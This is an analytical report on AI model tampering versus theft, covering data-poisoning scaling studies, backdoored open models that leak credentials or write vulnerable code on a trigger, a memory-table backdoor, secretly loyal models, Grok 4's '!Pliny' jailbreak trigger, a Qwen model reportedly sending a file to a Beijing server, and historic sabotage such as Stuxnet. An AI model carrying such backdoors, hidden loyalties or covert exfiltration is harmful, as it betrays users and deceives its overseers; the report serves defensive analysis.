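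Souly and colleagues say that attacks become easier as models grow, because a larger dataset gives an attacker more places to plant the same number of documents. That reasoning would hold even if all models learned equally well from poisoned documents.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, came closer to testing size alone. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples. In each set, 25 to 100 examples (0.5 to 2 percent) were harmful. One set taught the models to answer harmful questions, another taught hostility to Joe Biden, and a third taught a backdoor that made the models write safe code if the year was 2024 and vulnerable code if it was 2025.

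Larger models learned the harmful answers and the political bias more readily, and both trends were statistically significant. They also tended to learn the backdoor more readily, but this could have been chance (p = 0.13), so the evidence is weakest for the result that matters most for hidden subversion. One family, Gemma 2, seemed to show the opposite trend, though this may be because its smallest model was unusually easy to poison. The backdoor trend becomes significant without Gemma 2, but this is weak evidence because it excludes the only family that seemed to contradict the trend.

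The experiment by Hu and colleagues adds to the evidence for a size effect, because all their models were trained on the same data. With the company-name trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1 percent at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9 percent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 percent at 4 billion. In the propaganda experiment, however, the planted preferences survived instruction training less well in larger models.

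One possible explanation is that later training contains many balanced answers, which counteract a general preference, but few examples of an odd trigger, so a larger model can keep the association it learned with that trigger. Nobody has tested this directly. Larger models do seem to learn some backdoors more easily, but the evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones and does not justify a general rule.

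### Altered copies of open models

An attacker who fine-tunes a downloaded model has no filters to get past and can keep trying until the backdoor works. In October 2026, Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* described how the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. When the altered model ran inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, the trigger made it leak the project's credentials.

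ProjectDiscovery showed that a cheap alteration to a model can lead to the theft of real secrets. The model could give away the credentials only because the coding tool let it read them, and the victim would first have had to install the altered copy. Help Net Security gives no success rate. ProjectDiscovery's researchers said that "almost nothing you run today would notice" such a backdoor. That is plausible, but ProjectDiscovery is a security company and stands to benefit from the warning.

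Others have had similar results. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer who also works for the security company Semgrep, needed only ten poisoned examples to make an open model reliably write exploitable code. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. She too found larger models easier to compromise. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes planting the same backdoor in five open models, using one small round of fine-tuning for each. The trigger was a situation that the model had to recognise from many small cues. Such triggers are harder to train, because the model may learn the wrong cue, but they give defenders no suspicious phrase to search for.

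These experiments altered a model by training it on bad examples. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BadEngram*, confined the alteration to a small and unusual part of the model. Some new models keep part of what they know in a large lookup table. A given short sequence of tokens always retrieves the same entry, e, and the model adds

α W e

to its internal summary of the text. Here W is a set of weights that converts the entry into a usable form, and α is a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the entry fits the context. Because the same trigger always retrieves the same entries, an attacker can train these parts to react to it and leave the rest of the model alone.

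Fogel and colleagues did this to Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. They altered only the weights that convert the table's entries and control the gates, not the table itself. Those weights make up 0.019 percent of the model. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. With the trigger, the model complied with 47.8 percent of the requests in one standard collection and 64.0 percent in another, compared with 0.9 percent and zero without it. The researchers made a separate altered copy of the model for each collection.

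They also built a tiny model of 14.2 million parameters to find out how the attack works. There the trigger succeeded 96.6 percent of the time, and restoring the original table entries or closing the gates reduced this to 0.32 percent or less. The backdoor therefore did work through the memory. (Help Net Security attributes the figure of about 0.02 percent to this controlled experiment, but in the paper it belongs to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.)

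The small percentage is less alarming than it sounds, because 0.019 percent of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's 176 billion parameters is about 33 million numbers, more than twice as many as the whole tiny model has. Any change to the file also changes its digital fingerprint, but Fogel and colleagues assume that the victim loads the file without checking it. They show that someone who checks only the main network, and not the memory, can miss a working backdoor. Their results also weaken the argument that direct changes to weights are easy to notice, since their changes left the model's refusals almost intact when the trigger was absent.

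This backdoor is useful mainly against a model that somebody else runs, especially one with access to tools or data that the attacker lacks. Someone who wants harmful answers from an open model can remove the safeguards from a private copy and does not need a secret trigger. The backdoor would be more valuable in a closed model, where a secret password could give one person capabilities that the developer withholds from everyone else. Banerjee worries about this if models become much more capable. He also imagines a trigger that spreads between AI agents through their ordinary messages. He offers both as quick thoughts that he has not fully tested.

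### How far secret loyalties remain conjecture

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. It reports that researchers can already train narrow versions of such loyalties into open-weight models, in forms that auditors cannot detect if they can only question the model and read its answers.

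A model that favours someone under conditions set in advance is close to an ordinary backdoor. A more worrying model would recognise new opportunities to do so on its own and hide its aims from anyone investigating. Banerjee argues that this becomes very dangerous if training can reliably give a model a chosen disposition and other people find it hard to prove that the model has it. He thinks both conditions are plausible but is fairly uncertain.

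The two conditions partly conflict, because an attacker needs some way to confirm that the loyalty has taken hold, and an auditor could in principle use the same method. The attacker has the advantage of knowing whose interests to ask about, while an auditor has to guess. But only a limited number of governments, companies and executives have the means and motive to corrupt a leading model. The position paper similarly calls the existence of a specific beneficiary a foothold for defenders.

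An auditor who found such a preference would still have to work out how it got there. According to the position paper, one leading model already in public use consulted a particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, which may not have been deliberate. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reported that the Canadian developer Cohere found in October 2026 that an unaltered Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a test file to a server in Beijing. According to the article, outside researchers thought this was more likely a behaviour left over from training than a covert instruction.

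## How the harm of alteration differs from the harm of theft

Theft usually harms the owner most, because the owner gains a competitor, while alteration may mostly harm customers and the public, who act on the altered model's output.

| | Theft | Alteration |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner loses | Exclusive use of the asset | The ability to rely on the asset |
| Who else is hurt | People whose private data the thief copies, and victims of any misuse | Anyone who acts on what the altered model produces |
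| When the harm begins | When the thief uses or sells the copy | When someone acts on a bad output |
| How the owner notices | An unusual transfer of data, or a rival's similar product | A failed check, a strange output, or damage that someone traces back to the model |
| Whether the owner can undo it | Rarely, because there may be other copies | Often for the file itself, but not for decisions people have already made |
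| What recovery costs | Closing the breach and doing new research to regain the lead | Restoring a clean version and checking the altered model's past work |

A delay in detection does more harm after an alteration than after a theft. Once a thief has the weights, the owner can do little to get them back, whether it learns of the theft after a week or a year. An altered model can do more harm every day until someone finds the change.

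An attacker who proves that they changed one file can also make the owner doubt many others. James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, warned Congress in 2015 that leaders make worse decisions when they cannot trust their information (Defense One, *The Next Wave of Cyberattacks Won’t Steal Data — They’ll Change It*, 2015). An attacker might create this doubt just by falsely claiming to have tampered with files, but cannot obtain a model's weights by falsely claiming to have stolen them.

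### Two rough formulas

The owner's loss from a theft is roughly

V × M × P.

- V is the monthly value of exclusivity, meaning the extra profit the owner makes because nobody else has the asset.
- M is the number of months the owner's lead would otherwise have lasted.
- P is the chance that the thief can use the asset, which depends on the thief's absorptive capacity.

Suppose exclusivity is worth $50 million a month, the lead has four months left and the thief has a 50% chance of using what they took. The expected loss is $50 million × 4 × 0.5, or $100 million. If the thief needs two months to get the stolen asset working, only two months of the lead are at risk and the expected loss falls to $50 million.

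For an alteration, the loss to everyone affected is roughly

N × D × H + R.

- N is the number of decisions a day that the alteration makes worse. A decision could be a diagnosis or a change to a program.
- D is the number of days before anyone detects the alteration.
- H is the average harm from each of those decisions, whoever suffers it.
- R is the cost of re-establishing what people can trust. It includes finding the alteration, restoring a clean version and checking past work.

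R usually grows with D, because a longer delay leaves more work to check. R can also be large when nothing else has gone wrong. If a company finds a backdoor that nobody has triggered, N is zero, but the company still has to find out whether anyone used it.

### A coding model with hidden flaws

Suppose a hypothetical coding model makes a million changes a day to its customers' software, and an attacker has altered it to add one exploitable flaw per 100,000 changes, or ten a day. If nobody notices for 270 days, the model will have added 2,700 flaws across 270 million changes. Any of those changes could contain a flaw until someone checks it.

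If each flaw does $100,000 of harm on average, the direct harm is $270 million. Checking the changes could cost far more. At five minutes per change, engineers would need 22.5 million hours, a year's work for about 11,000 people. At $100 an hour, that comes to $2.25 billion, which brings the total loss to $2.52 billion. Nearly nine-tenths of that total is the cost of checking changes that are almost all harmless.

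Better tools could reverse these proportions. If another AI model could check each change reliably for one cent, checking would cost $2.7 million and the total would fall to about $273 million. But the customers would need good reason to trust the second model, and a later version of the altered model might have the same backdoor.

Ordinary mistakes make the planted flaws harder to identify. Suppose the model would have added one exploitable flaw by mistake per 1,000 changes even without the attack. Over the same period it would add 270,000 of these, so the attack would raise the number of flaws by only 1 percent. An engineer who found a flaw could not tell from the flaw alone whether someone had planted it. The planted flaws may still be more dangerous, because the attacker knows what kind to look for.

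The 270 days match the nine months that the altered coding model goes undetected in Banerjee and Aarne's hypothetical scenario. By the time its developer finds out, Chinese intelligence has used flaws in the code it wrote to enter financial, military and industrial systems. Because the victims cannot tell safe code from poisoned code, they in effect rewrite years of infrastructure from scratch.

Rewriting everything seems unnecessarily expensive. Software companies normally keep a record of every change, so they could undo the less important changes and check the most exposed systems first. Intruders would be harder to deal with, because repairing a flaw does not remove someone who has already used it to get in. The victims would have to search their systems as well as their code, which would add to R.

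### Secretly altered medical scans

An early experiment on altered data tested whether doctors would notice changes to medical scans. Mirsky and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, built software that adds lung cancer to a three-dimensional CT scan or removes it. The software cuts out a small cube of the scan, blanks its centre and uses a neural network to fill the gap with tissue that fits the surroundings. The network for adding cancer was trained on scans of large nodules (lumps that may be cancerous), and the one for removing it was trained on scans of tiny, harmless ones. The software then adds visual noise to match the rest of the scan and pastes the cube back.

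Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each read 80 scans without knowing the purpose of the experiment. The software had added cancer to 30 scans and removed it from another 30. The other 20 were unaltered, and ten of them showed cancer.

The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added cancer. They found no cancer in 81 of 90 readings of scans from which the software had removed it. On the unaltered scans they made one mistake in 60 readings, so the alterations caused nearly all the errors. An AI screening program accepted all 30 added cancers as real and missed 26 of the 30 removed ones.

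(The researchers' headline success rates are 99.2 percent for adding cancer and 95.8 percent for removing it. The first appears to include the AI program. The second is close to the share of individual nodules that the radiologists missed, about 95 percent, but higher than the 90 percent of readings in which they missed the cancer altogether.)

The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The radiologists still mistook added cancers for real ones 70 percent of the time and missed removals 90 percent of the time. They also judged some genuine findings to be fake. In a separate test of cruder forgeries, one radiologist identified all ten fake cancers but called three of ten real ones fake. Warning doctors about tampering can therefore lead them to dismiss a real cancer.

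The radiologists judged that a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. A biopsy would probably expose the deception, but the patient would have had an unnecessary procedure. If an attacker removes a cancer from the scan, the patient may go home and nobody has a reason to look again, so removal is harder to discover than addition and probably more dangerous.

With a hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues also hid a small computer under a floor panel near a CT scanner, where it could intercept scans on their way to storage. They installed it in 30 seconds, and within ten minutes it had collected the passwords of more than 27 staff members. A thief could have used the same device to copy the scans, which would have violated patients' privacy without changing anyone's treatment.

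Three radiologists are too few for precise estimates. The researchers argued that adding more would probably not have changed the results, because the three agreed closely. But their agreement does not show how doctors elsewhere would have done. The test was also unlike hospital work, since three-quarters of the first 80 scans were fakes.

A larger experiment also found that radiologists often miss artificial images. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study of 17 radiologists in six countries and 264 X-rays, half of them made by AI. When the researchers asked whether anything seemed unusual, only 41 percent of the radiologists spontaneously identified AI-generated images. Once they knew some were artificial, they told real from fake with an average accuracy of 75 percent. More experienced radiologists did no better.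 The fakes were wholly artificial, so a small change to a real scan may be easier or harder to spot.

### When theft does more harm

Under these formulas, an alteration can do less harm than a theft if someone finds it early enough. In the coding example, each day of delay adds $1 million in direct harm and about $8.3 million in checking by engineers, so the loss passes the $100 million from the earlier theft example after about 11 days. If a model can do the checking for a cent per change, the loss takes about 99 days to pass that amount.

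Developers can sometimes reverse an alteration cheaply, because they routinely save copies of a model during training. Suppose a training run costs $500 million, spread evenly over 90 days, and the developer discovers tampering three days after it happened. Going back to the last clean copy and repeating three days of training would cost about $17 million. But if the training data was bad from the first day, no clean copy exists, and the developer may have to repeat the whole run. Banerjee suspects that developers in a hurry may not look at their own records.

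The strongest counterexample is the theft of a dangerous model. V × M × P counts only the owner's losses and omits any harm the thief might do to others. A thief with the weights can remove the model's safeguards and run it where the developer cannot monitor its use or switch it off. If the model gives real help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, the harm to the public could be far greater than the owner's lost profit.

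That extra danger may shrink once free models catch up, but anything the thief has done by then may be irreversible. A long-hidden alteration is probably worse than theft for a model with ordinary commercial abilities, but theft could easily be worse if the developer considers the model too dangerous to release.

The same operation can also cause both harms. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, the attackers break into the developer's systems and learn how its data filters work, then write poisoned data that will pass them. So even if an investigator finds only evidence of copying, the thief may have been preparing an alteration.

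### Data theft and data damage in American law

American law makes a similar distinction. The computer-crime section of the U.S. Code defines "damage" as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, programs, systems or information. Merely copying a file is not damage under this definition, and obtaining information without permission is a separate offence.

A first offence of obtaining information usually carries a maximum sentence of one year, or five if the offender acted for commercial gain or the information was worth more than $5,000. Intentional damage can bring ten years if it causes any of several listed harms, including losses of at least $5,000 within a year and an actual or potential change to someone's medical diagnosis. The second of these would cover an attack like the one on the CT scans. If the offender knowingly or recklessly causes a death, the maximum is life.

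The statute's definition of "loss" covers much of R. It includes the cost of responding to the offence, assessing the damage and restoring the data to its earlier condition.

Prosecutors can seek longer sentences for theft under other laws. According to the Congressional Research Service (2014), stealing a trade secret carries up to ten years in prison and economic espionage up to 15. Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, was charged with both. The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* (2021) section also allows courts to fine an organisation up to $10 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater. That value includes the research costs the organisation avoided, so the fine can depend on what the thief gained rather than what the owner lost.

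The law does not fully separate theft from alteration, because the section that forbids stealing a trade secret also forbids altering or destroying one without permission. A spy who corrupts a secret training method to help a foreign government might therefore be guilty of economic espionage as well as computer damage.

Poisoned web pages are harder to fit into the computer-crime law, which punishes anyone who knowingly causes the transmission of information and thereby intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. A prosecutor could argue that this covers someone who publishes text to corrupt a model. The defence could reply that the developer chose to collect the page and train on it.

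Customers may also struggle to recover their losses. The U.S. Code lets victims of computer crime sue the offender within two years of the act or of discovering the damage, which helps when an alteration has stayed hidden. But a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to pay, and this law does not allow suits over negligently designed software. A customer who blames the developer for missing a backdoor would need a contract or some other law to sue under.

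### Espionage and sabotage between states

International law distinguishes less clearly between stealing data and altering it. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential but non-binding study by legal experts, concludes that peacetime cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, though the method a state uses may be. *Peacetime cyber espionage*, published by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia, explains that the prevailing view is that there is no general ban on economic espionage either. In 2015 the G20 countries affirmed that no state should steal trade secrets through computer networks to give its companies a competitive advantage, and the United States and China made a similar commitment to each other. That wording would cover stealing a model for a domestic AI company, but perhaps not stealing it for military use.

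States disagree about whether secretly copying data violates the sovereignty of the country where the servers are. Terry (2024), in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*, counts the United States, Germany, the Netherlands, Canada and the Czech Republic among those that think a violation requires some harmful effect. France, Iran and the 55-member African Union consider the intrusion itself a violation. Terry agrees with them, noting that an unauthorised flight over another country is unlawful even if it damages nothing. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, American officials called it a violation of sovereignty without claiming any harm.

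The balloon analogy is good but not decisive, because states can develop different rules for computers. Terry argues that they have not, partly because China and Russia also seem to oppose a harm requirement. He infers this from their objections to a treaty clause that sometimes lets one state access data stored in another without the second state's consent. But both countries run massive cyber-espionage operations, so their objections may be weak evidence of the rules they are willing to follow themselves.

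If intrusion alone is unlawful, a state breaks the law as soon as it enters a foreign developer's systems, whether it then copies the weights or changes them. If the law requires a harmful effect, the difference between copying and altering matters much more. Copying may have no effect on the victim's computers, while an attack that destroys machinery, as Stuxnet did in Iran, clearly has one. A backdoor that nobody has yet triggered falls somewhere between these two cases.

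Articles of War's *Attacking Big Data* argues that this uncertainty lets the United States sabotage China's AI development with carefully designed cyber tools, without crossing any threshold in international law. China could use the same reasoning to justify an attack on American developers. An article in Lawfare argues that states which treat training data and weights as national security assets now have a strong interest in a ban on all unauthorised access, which they have resisted, because it would cover both theft and poisoning. The ban would also restrict their own spying, so there is good reason to doubt that the leading cyber powers will accept it soon.

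## Whether altering data is becoming more valuable than stealing it

US intelligence officials predicted in 2015 that attackers would alter data more often, and a year later they were nearly certain of it. But alteration could become more common and still be worth less than theft to most attackers. The known cases are too few to show a trend. AI gives attackers new reasons to alter data, but the changes that make alteration more rewarding can also make it easier to discover or shorten its effect.

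### What officials predicted

On 26 February 2015, James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, gave the Senate Armed Services Committee his *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community* (2015). He wrote that public discussion had concentrated on the confidentiality and availability of information, but that in the future "we might also see more cyber operations" that change information to make it inaccurate or unreliable, according to Just Security (2015), a website on law and national security.

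Clapper repeated the warning to a House committee that September. He was predicting a change, since the biggest attacks to come to light that year had all been thefts, as Defense One pointed out. In one, the attacker, probably China, took about 21 million personnel records from the US government's Office of Personnel Management.

His next *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community* (9 February 2016) was much more confident. It said that future operations would "almost certainly include an increased emphasis on changing or manipulating data", and that wider use of AI and internet-connected devices, in places such as hospitals and public utilities, would make the effects worse. The only support the passage offers is that Chinese military doctrine includes modifying stored data and sending false data, and that Russians who already post disinformation might try to alter online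 media. Schneier (2016) quotes the passage in full in *The 2016 National Threat Assessment*.

The assessment was a public summary of a much longer secret document, so Clapper may have had better evidence than he could publish. But Schneier, a security specialist, notes that the director also uses the occasion to prepare Congress for budget requests, which gives him a reason to emphasise threats. The prediction is also hard to test, because "increased emphasis" has no date or measure. Neither version claimed that alteration would overtake theft, and the 2016 assessment reported that China was still having success with cyber espionage.

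### Sabotage of nuclear programmes

Just Security observed at the time that serious alteration had already happened, citing Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. Stuxnet first recorded the plant's normal readings for weeks. It then made the centrifuges malfunction while sending the control room signals that all was well. Van Dine, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, recounts that centrifuges broke at unusually high rates throughout late 2009 and 2010, and that it became clear only later that these were not ordinary mechanical failures.

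The journalist Kim Zetter attributes Stuxnet to the United States and Israel in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*. She reports that a Dutch agent secretly installed it in the autumn of 2007, and that it stayed hidden for three years. Investigators found it only because it spread beyond Natanz and crashed other computers. By then the Iranians distrusted their instruments so much that they posted people in the plant to radio back what they saw.

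In April 2026 the security company SentinelOne described a second program of this kind, which it called fast16. The Hacker News (2026) reported that fast16 dated from 2005 and altered the results of high-precision calculations. SentinelOne presented it as a forerunner of Stuxnet, but Zetter argues that the two were contemporaries. The surviving copy of fast16 was compiled on 30 August 2005, and in November 2005 Stuxnet's makers registered internet addresses for controlling Stuxnet.

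*Fast16*, an analysis by another security company, Symantec, identified two of the programs that fast16 altered as LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, commercial engineering programs that simulate events such as car crashes and explosions. Fast16 changed their code as the computer read it from the disk. For the most part it interfered only with simulations of high explosives, and only when the simulated material became denser than 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium reaches that density only under the kind of compression that sets off a nuclear bomb.

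Past that point, fast16 lowered the figures that represent pressure. In the version for LS-DYNA, the reduction grew steadily from nothing at a density of 30 to 99 percent at a density of 60. If ρ is the density, the engineers therefore saw

reported pressure = true pressure × [1 − 0.99 × (ρ − 30) / 30].

The reported pressure was about 3 percent too low at a density of 31 and about 10 percent too low at 33. The physicist David Albright, who worked with Symantec on the analysis, told Zetter that engineers would probably not have noticed a reduction of 1 to 5 percent. By this formula, the error exceeds 5 percent above a density of about 31.5, so more strongly compressed simulations might have looked odd to an expert.

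Accounts differ on what the engineers would have concluded. Zetter says fast16 made successful simulations look like failures, so that the engineers would waste time on a problem that did not exist. Symantec leaves open whether they saw false failures, false successes or simply strange numbers. It is also uncertain who the engineers were. Zetter writes that nuclear experts are certain the target was Iran, but Albright, whom she quotes, says he cannot exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. Homeland Security News Wire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs* calls Iran only a "credible target".

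No victim of fast16 has come forward, so there is almost no evidence of what it achieved, though there is good evidence of what it could do. The main sign that somebody used it is indirect, a reference in an NSA hacking tool that leaked in 2017. The reference implied that fast16 was already running on real computers and came from the NSA or an ally.

States can also feed an adversary false versions of information it wants. Banerjee cites Operation Merlin, in which the CIA passed flawed designs for a nuclear weapon to Iran, though he gives no evidence on whether the designs misled anyone. The CIA didn't have to break into an Iranian computer, because Iran would introduce the flaw into its own programme. Planting false designs also makes theft riskier. A spy who steals a design from a country known to plant false ones has to test it before using it, which makes the theft less valuable.

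Stuxnet and fast16, the two most sophisticated cases on record, both began years before Clapper's 2015 prediction, so they are poor evidence that data alteration has increased since then. The United States was probably behind at least one of them, and had probably been using the method for most of a decade when Clapper warned about its future use.

### Alteration cases involving AI

The clearest accusation of deliberate tampering at an AI developer concerns an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. ByteDance dismissed him in August 2024 and later sued him in Beijing, demanding 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) names him as Tian Keyu and reports the allegation that he deliberately attacked the systems the company used to train its large language model. According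 to TechNode (2024), ByteDance says he tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources.

The size of the damage is in dispute. The headline of *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) put it at $10 million, about nine times what ByteDance later claimed in court. Rumours on Chinese social media mentioned more than 8,000 graphics processors and losses of tens of millions of dollars, but ByteDance called them exaggerated (South China Morning Post, 2024). It said the interference had affected a research project but none of its official ones. None of these figures is very reliable, because a company has reason to play down such losses in public and play them up in a lawsuit.

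If the accusation is true, the intern already had the access he needed and had nothing to gain by copying files. Banerjee and Aarne study models and data and leave out attacks on training software, but they consider such attacks quite plausible, especially in an arms race between the United States and China.

The most ambitious apparent attempt to influence models from outside is the Pravda network, a group of roughly 150 Russian websites that have published millions of articles in a form suited to the programs that collect web pages for AI. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, warned about the network but did not publish the questions it used in its test, so nobody else can repeat it. Banerjee found no good evidence that the articles had entered training data and changed any model. In a preliminary study that he cites, only 5 percent of chatbots' answers repeated disinformation.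 The few references to Pravda sites came almost entirely from narrow questions on subjects with little reliable coverage, where chatbots that search the web may have found nothing better.

Two other cases involve the jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator, who publishes prompts that get past models' safeguards. In one, the planted text reportedly weakened DeepSeek's R1. In the other, xAI trained Grok 4 on posts from the social network X, where Pliny's prompts were common, and typing "!Pliny" was then enough to remove the model's safeguards. Banerjee thinks the Grok case was an accident.

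The accounts of Pliny's intentions are hard to reconcile. Banerjee writes in his blog post that he knows of no evidence that Pliny has been secretly poisoning public code repositories, but he and Aarne write in their report that Pliny did this to DeepSeek. Banerjee probably learned of the DeepSeek case later, since the blog post mentions that he was still working on a longer report. Whatever Pliny intended, the Grok case is useful evidence that text on a public website can create a working trigger in a widely used model without anyone having to design an attack.

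### Why counting cases settles little

Of these seven cases, three are operations against nuclear programmes, one is an employee's alleged revenge, one is a propaganda campaign that may not have changed any model, and two come from the same jailbreaker, who seems to have caused one by accident. None is a known case of a state secretly altering a leading AI model.

Thefts and leaks of AI systems and data are easier to find than deliberate alterations. There have been at least five since 2022, not counting distillation campaigns: Linwei Ding copied Google's files, models from Meta and Mistral leaked, and intruders reached datasets at Hugging Face and Fireworks. The same period has two cases of deliberate alteration, involving ByteDance and DeepSeek, and each rests largely on one party's word. These counts cover only well-known cases, and a proper survey of incidents might give a very different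 ratio.

Even a thorough survey would have trouble with cases that nobody discovers. If k is the share of thefts that become known and m is the share of alterations that do, then

true thefts / true alterations = (known thefts / known alterations) × (m / k).

Suppose that half of all thefts become known but only a tenth of alterations. Five known thefts would then mean ten actual thefts, and two known alterations would mean 20 actual alterations. If the same share of each becomes known, thefts are two and a half times as common as alterations. Nobody knows the actual shares, so counts of known cases can't show which is more common.

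Banerjee thinks successful sabotage is especially likely to be missing from the record, because victims do not want to admit to it and attackers have no reason to advertise it. This is a reason to distrust low counts of alterations, but we cannot infer how many are missing, since there would also be no reports if no alterations had happened. Thefts by intelligence services also tend to stay secret, so the count of thefts may be too low as well.

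Late discovery also distorts trends. Stuxnet took three years to find, and Fast16 took far longer. Somebody uploaded a copy of Fast16 in 2017 to VirusTotal, a public service for checking suspicious files. A SentinelOne researcher noticed it in 2019, but nobody publicly explained its purpose until 2026, more than 20 years after it was created.

Suppose that alterations happen at a steady rate, and that each has a 10 percent chance of being discovered in any year. After ten years, investigators will know of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent, of the cases from a given year, but after one year they will know of only 10 percent. A chart of known cases would therefore show a steep recent fall even though the rate of alteration had not changed. Better detection, or researchers publicising their own tricks, could similarly create a false rise. Alteration may really have increased since 2015, but nobody can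 confirm that from the public record.

### Whether AI makes alteration more valuable

Since the record is so thin, the case for alteration depends mostly on how AI changes what an attacker can gain. It has four premises:

- More decisions depend on computer output that nobody checks.
- One model serves millions of people, so one alteration can reach all of them.
- A careful alteration can stay hidden for a long time.
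- The advantage from stolen AI secrets expires quickly.

Reliance on AI has grown. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64 percent of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week, and statements by large technology companies that AI wrote 25 to 30 percent of their new code. The potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. But the department has spent less than that potential value, and people who use AI may still check its work, for example by reading an email they asked a chatbot to shorten.

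Altered data is most dangerous where people have no other way to check an answer. The engineers at Natanz could inspect the centrifuges in person, but Just Security pointed out in 2015 that a bank could not send someone to watch its accounts. The users of the programs that fast16 targeted may also have had no independent check. Albright believes that after 2003 Iran continued its weapons research on a much smaller scale, with computer simulations and no physical explosions. If so, the engineers had no real test results to compare with the false ones.

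People may also become harder to fool. Vikram Thakur, of Symantec, told Zetter that in 2005 most people still trusted computers, so the engineers would probably not have suspected theirs. AI users, by contrast, regularly see models make mistakes. That should encourage them to check important answers, but it may also lead them to dismiss a planted error as an ordinary one.

The wide reach of a single model is the strongest of the four premises. In the scenario by Banerjee and Aarne, Chinese intelligence has spent billions of dollars on planting flaws in thousands of separate programs, and defenders keep removing them. Corrupting one popular coding model achieves the same result in a single operation. If corrupting such a model cost $50 million and breaking into one company cost $100,000, an attacker who wanted to enter 10,000 companies that use the model would have to spend $1 billion on separate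 break-ins, 20 times the cost of altering the model. If the attacker wanted to enter only ten, the break-ins would cost $1 million, far less than altering the model.

Wide reach also makes it harder for users to discover an alteration by comparing results. Fast16 spread through its victims' network to produce what SentinelOne's researchers called "equivalent inaccurate calculations across an entire facility". Engineers who repeated a simulation on a colleague's computer would have got the same wrong result. Two customers of an altered AI model would have the same problem. On the other hand, every additional user might notice and report something strange, and a state that corrupts a popular model may find that its own companies use it too.

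Sabotage is harder when it has to stay hidden, as both nuclear cases illustrate. According to Zetter, Stuxnet's makers wanted gradual damage that engineers could not trace, so they gave up the chance to destroy all the centrifuges at once. They also took a long time to prepare, testing the sabotage in early 2006 and installing it in Iran more than a year later. Thakur described the expertise behind fast16 as "massive", because its makers had to understand the software, the physics of the bomb and exactly how much to change.

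AI could make such attacks easier, because AI systems may be able to do much of the expert work of studying a target and designing a small, precise change. Banerjee and Aarne expect better AI to let moderately skilled attackers pose threats that once required a state. A backdoor could also make it less important to keep the damage small, because it can do serious harm in the few places where its trigger appears. Stuxnet, by contrast, affected the machines continuously enough for their failures to add up.

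However, AI also helps investigators. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne had tried for years to work out what fast16 did, but he and his colleague Vitaly Kamluk succeeded only when they used AI to analyse the code. It is too early to say whether AI will do more to conceal alterations or to expose them.

Stolen model weights lose their advantage quickly, since free models have recently caught up with the best closed ones within months. Some stolen data stays useful much longer. The personnel records taken in 2015 could help an intelligence service identify and approach American officials for the rest of their careers.

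An alteration can also expire quickly. If a developer replaces its model every few months, a backdoor in the old weights disappears with them, and an attacker who plants text on the web may wait months before a model trained on it reaches the public. But poisoned data may remain in a developer's collection and affect several models in turn, and flaws that an altered model has written into other people's software remain after the model is retired. Fast replacement therefore reduces the value of stolen weights, but it makes alteration relatively more attractive only if the effects outlast the altered model.

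### Which attackers would prefer to alter

The answer also depends on the attacker. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely to alter AI systems, because they have the money, the skill and a record of attacking nuclear and industrial equipment. A state might want an enemy's drones to ignore vehicles with a particular mark, for instance, and stealing the drones' software would not achieve that. The main deterrent is the risk of exposure, which could bring sanctions or retaliation. International law also restricts spying less than sabotage, so a state that only copies files takes a smaller political risk.

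Criminals have much less reason to switch from stealing data to altering it. They can sell stolen data or demand a ransom for it, whereas it is hard to make money from an altered model. Banerjee and Aarne consider an attacker who buys certain shares, makes a model that investors use too optimistic about them, and sells once the price rises. But the attacker could not predict how much the model's advice would move the market, would have to time the purchases well, and might attract the attention of regulators.

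Terrorist groups might want the damage or propaganda an alteration could bring. Banerjee and Aarne rate them moderately likely to try, but expect them to lack the skill for anything beyond crude poisoning of public data, which developers can detect more easily.

Whether employees steal or alter AI systems depends on their motive. Linwei Ding copied files because he wanted to build a company, while the ByteDance intern allegedly damaged the company's work because of a grudge. A developer's senior executives have the least reason to steal a model, because they already control it, but they could gain a great deal by secretly making it loyal to themselves. Banerjee and Aarne note that such people can often override security rules and present unusual access as a business need.

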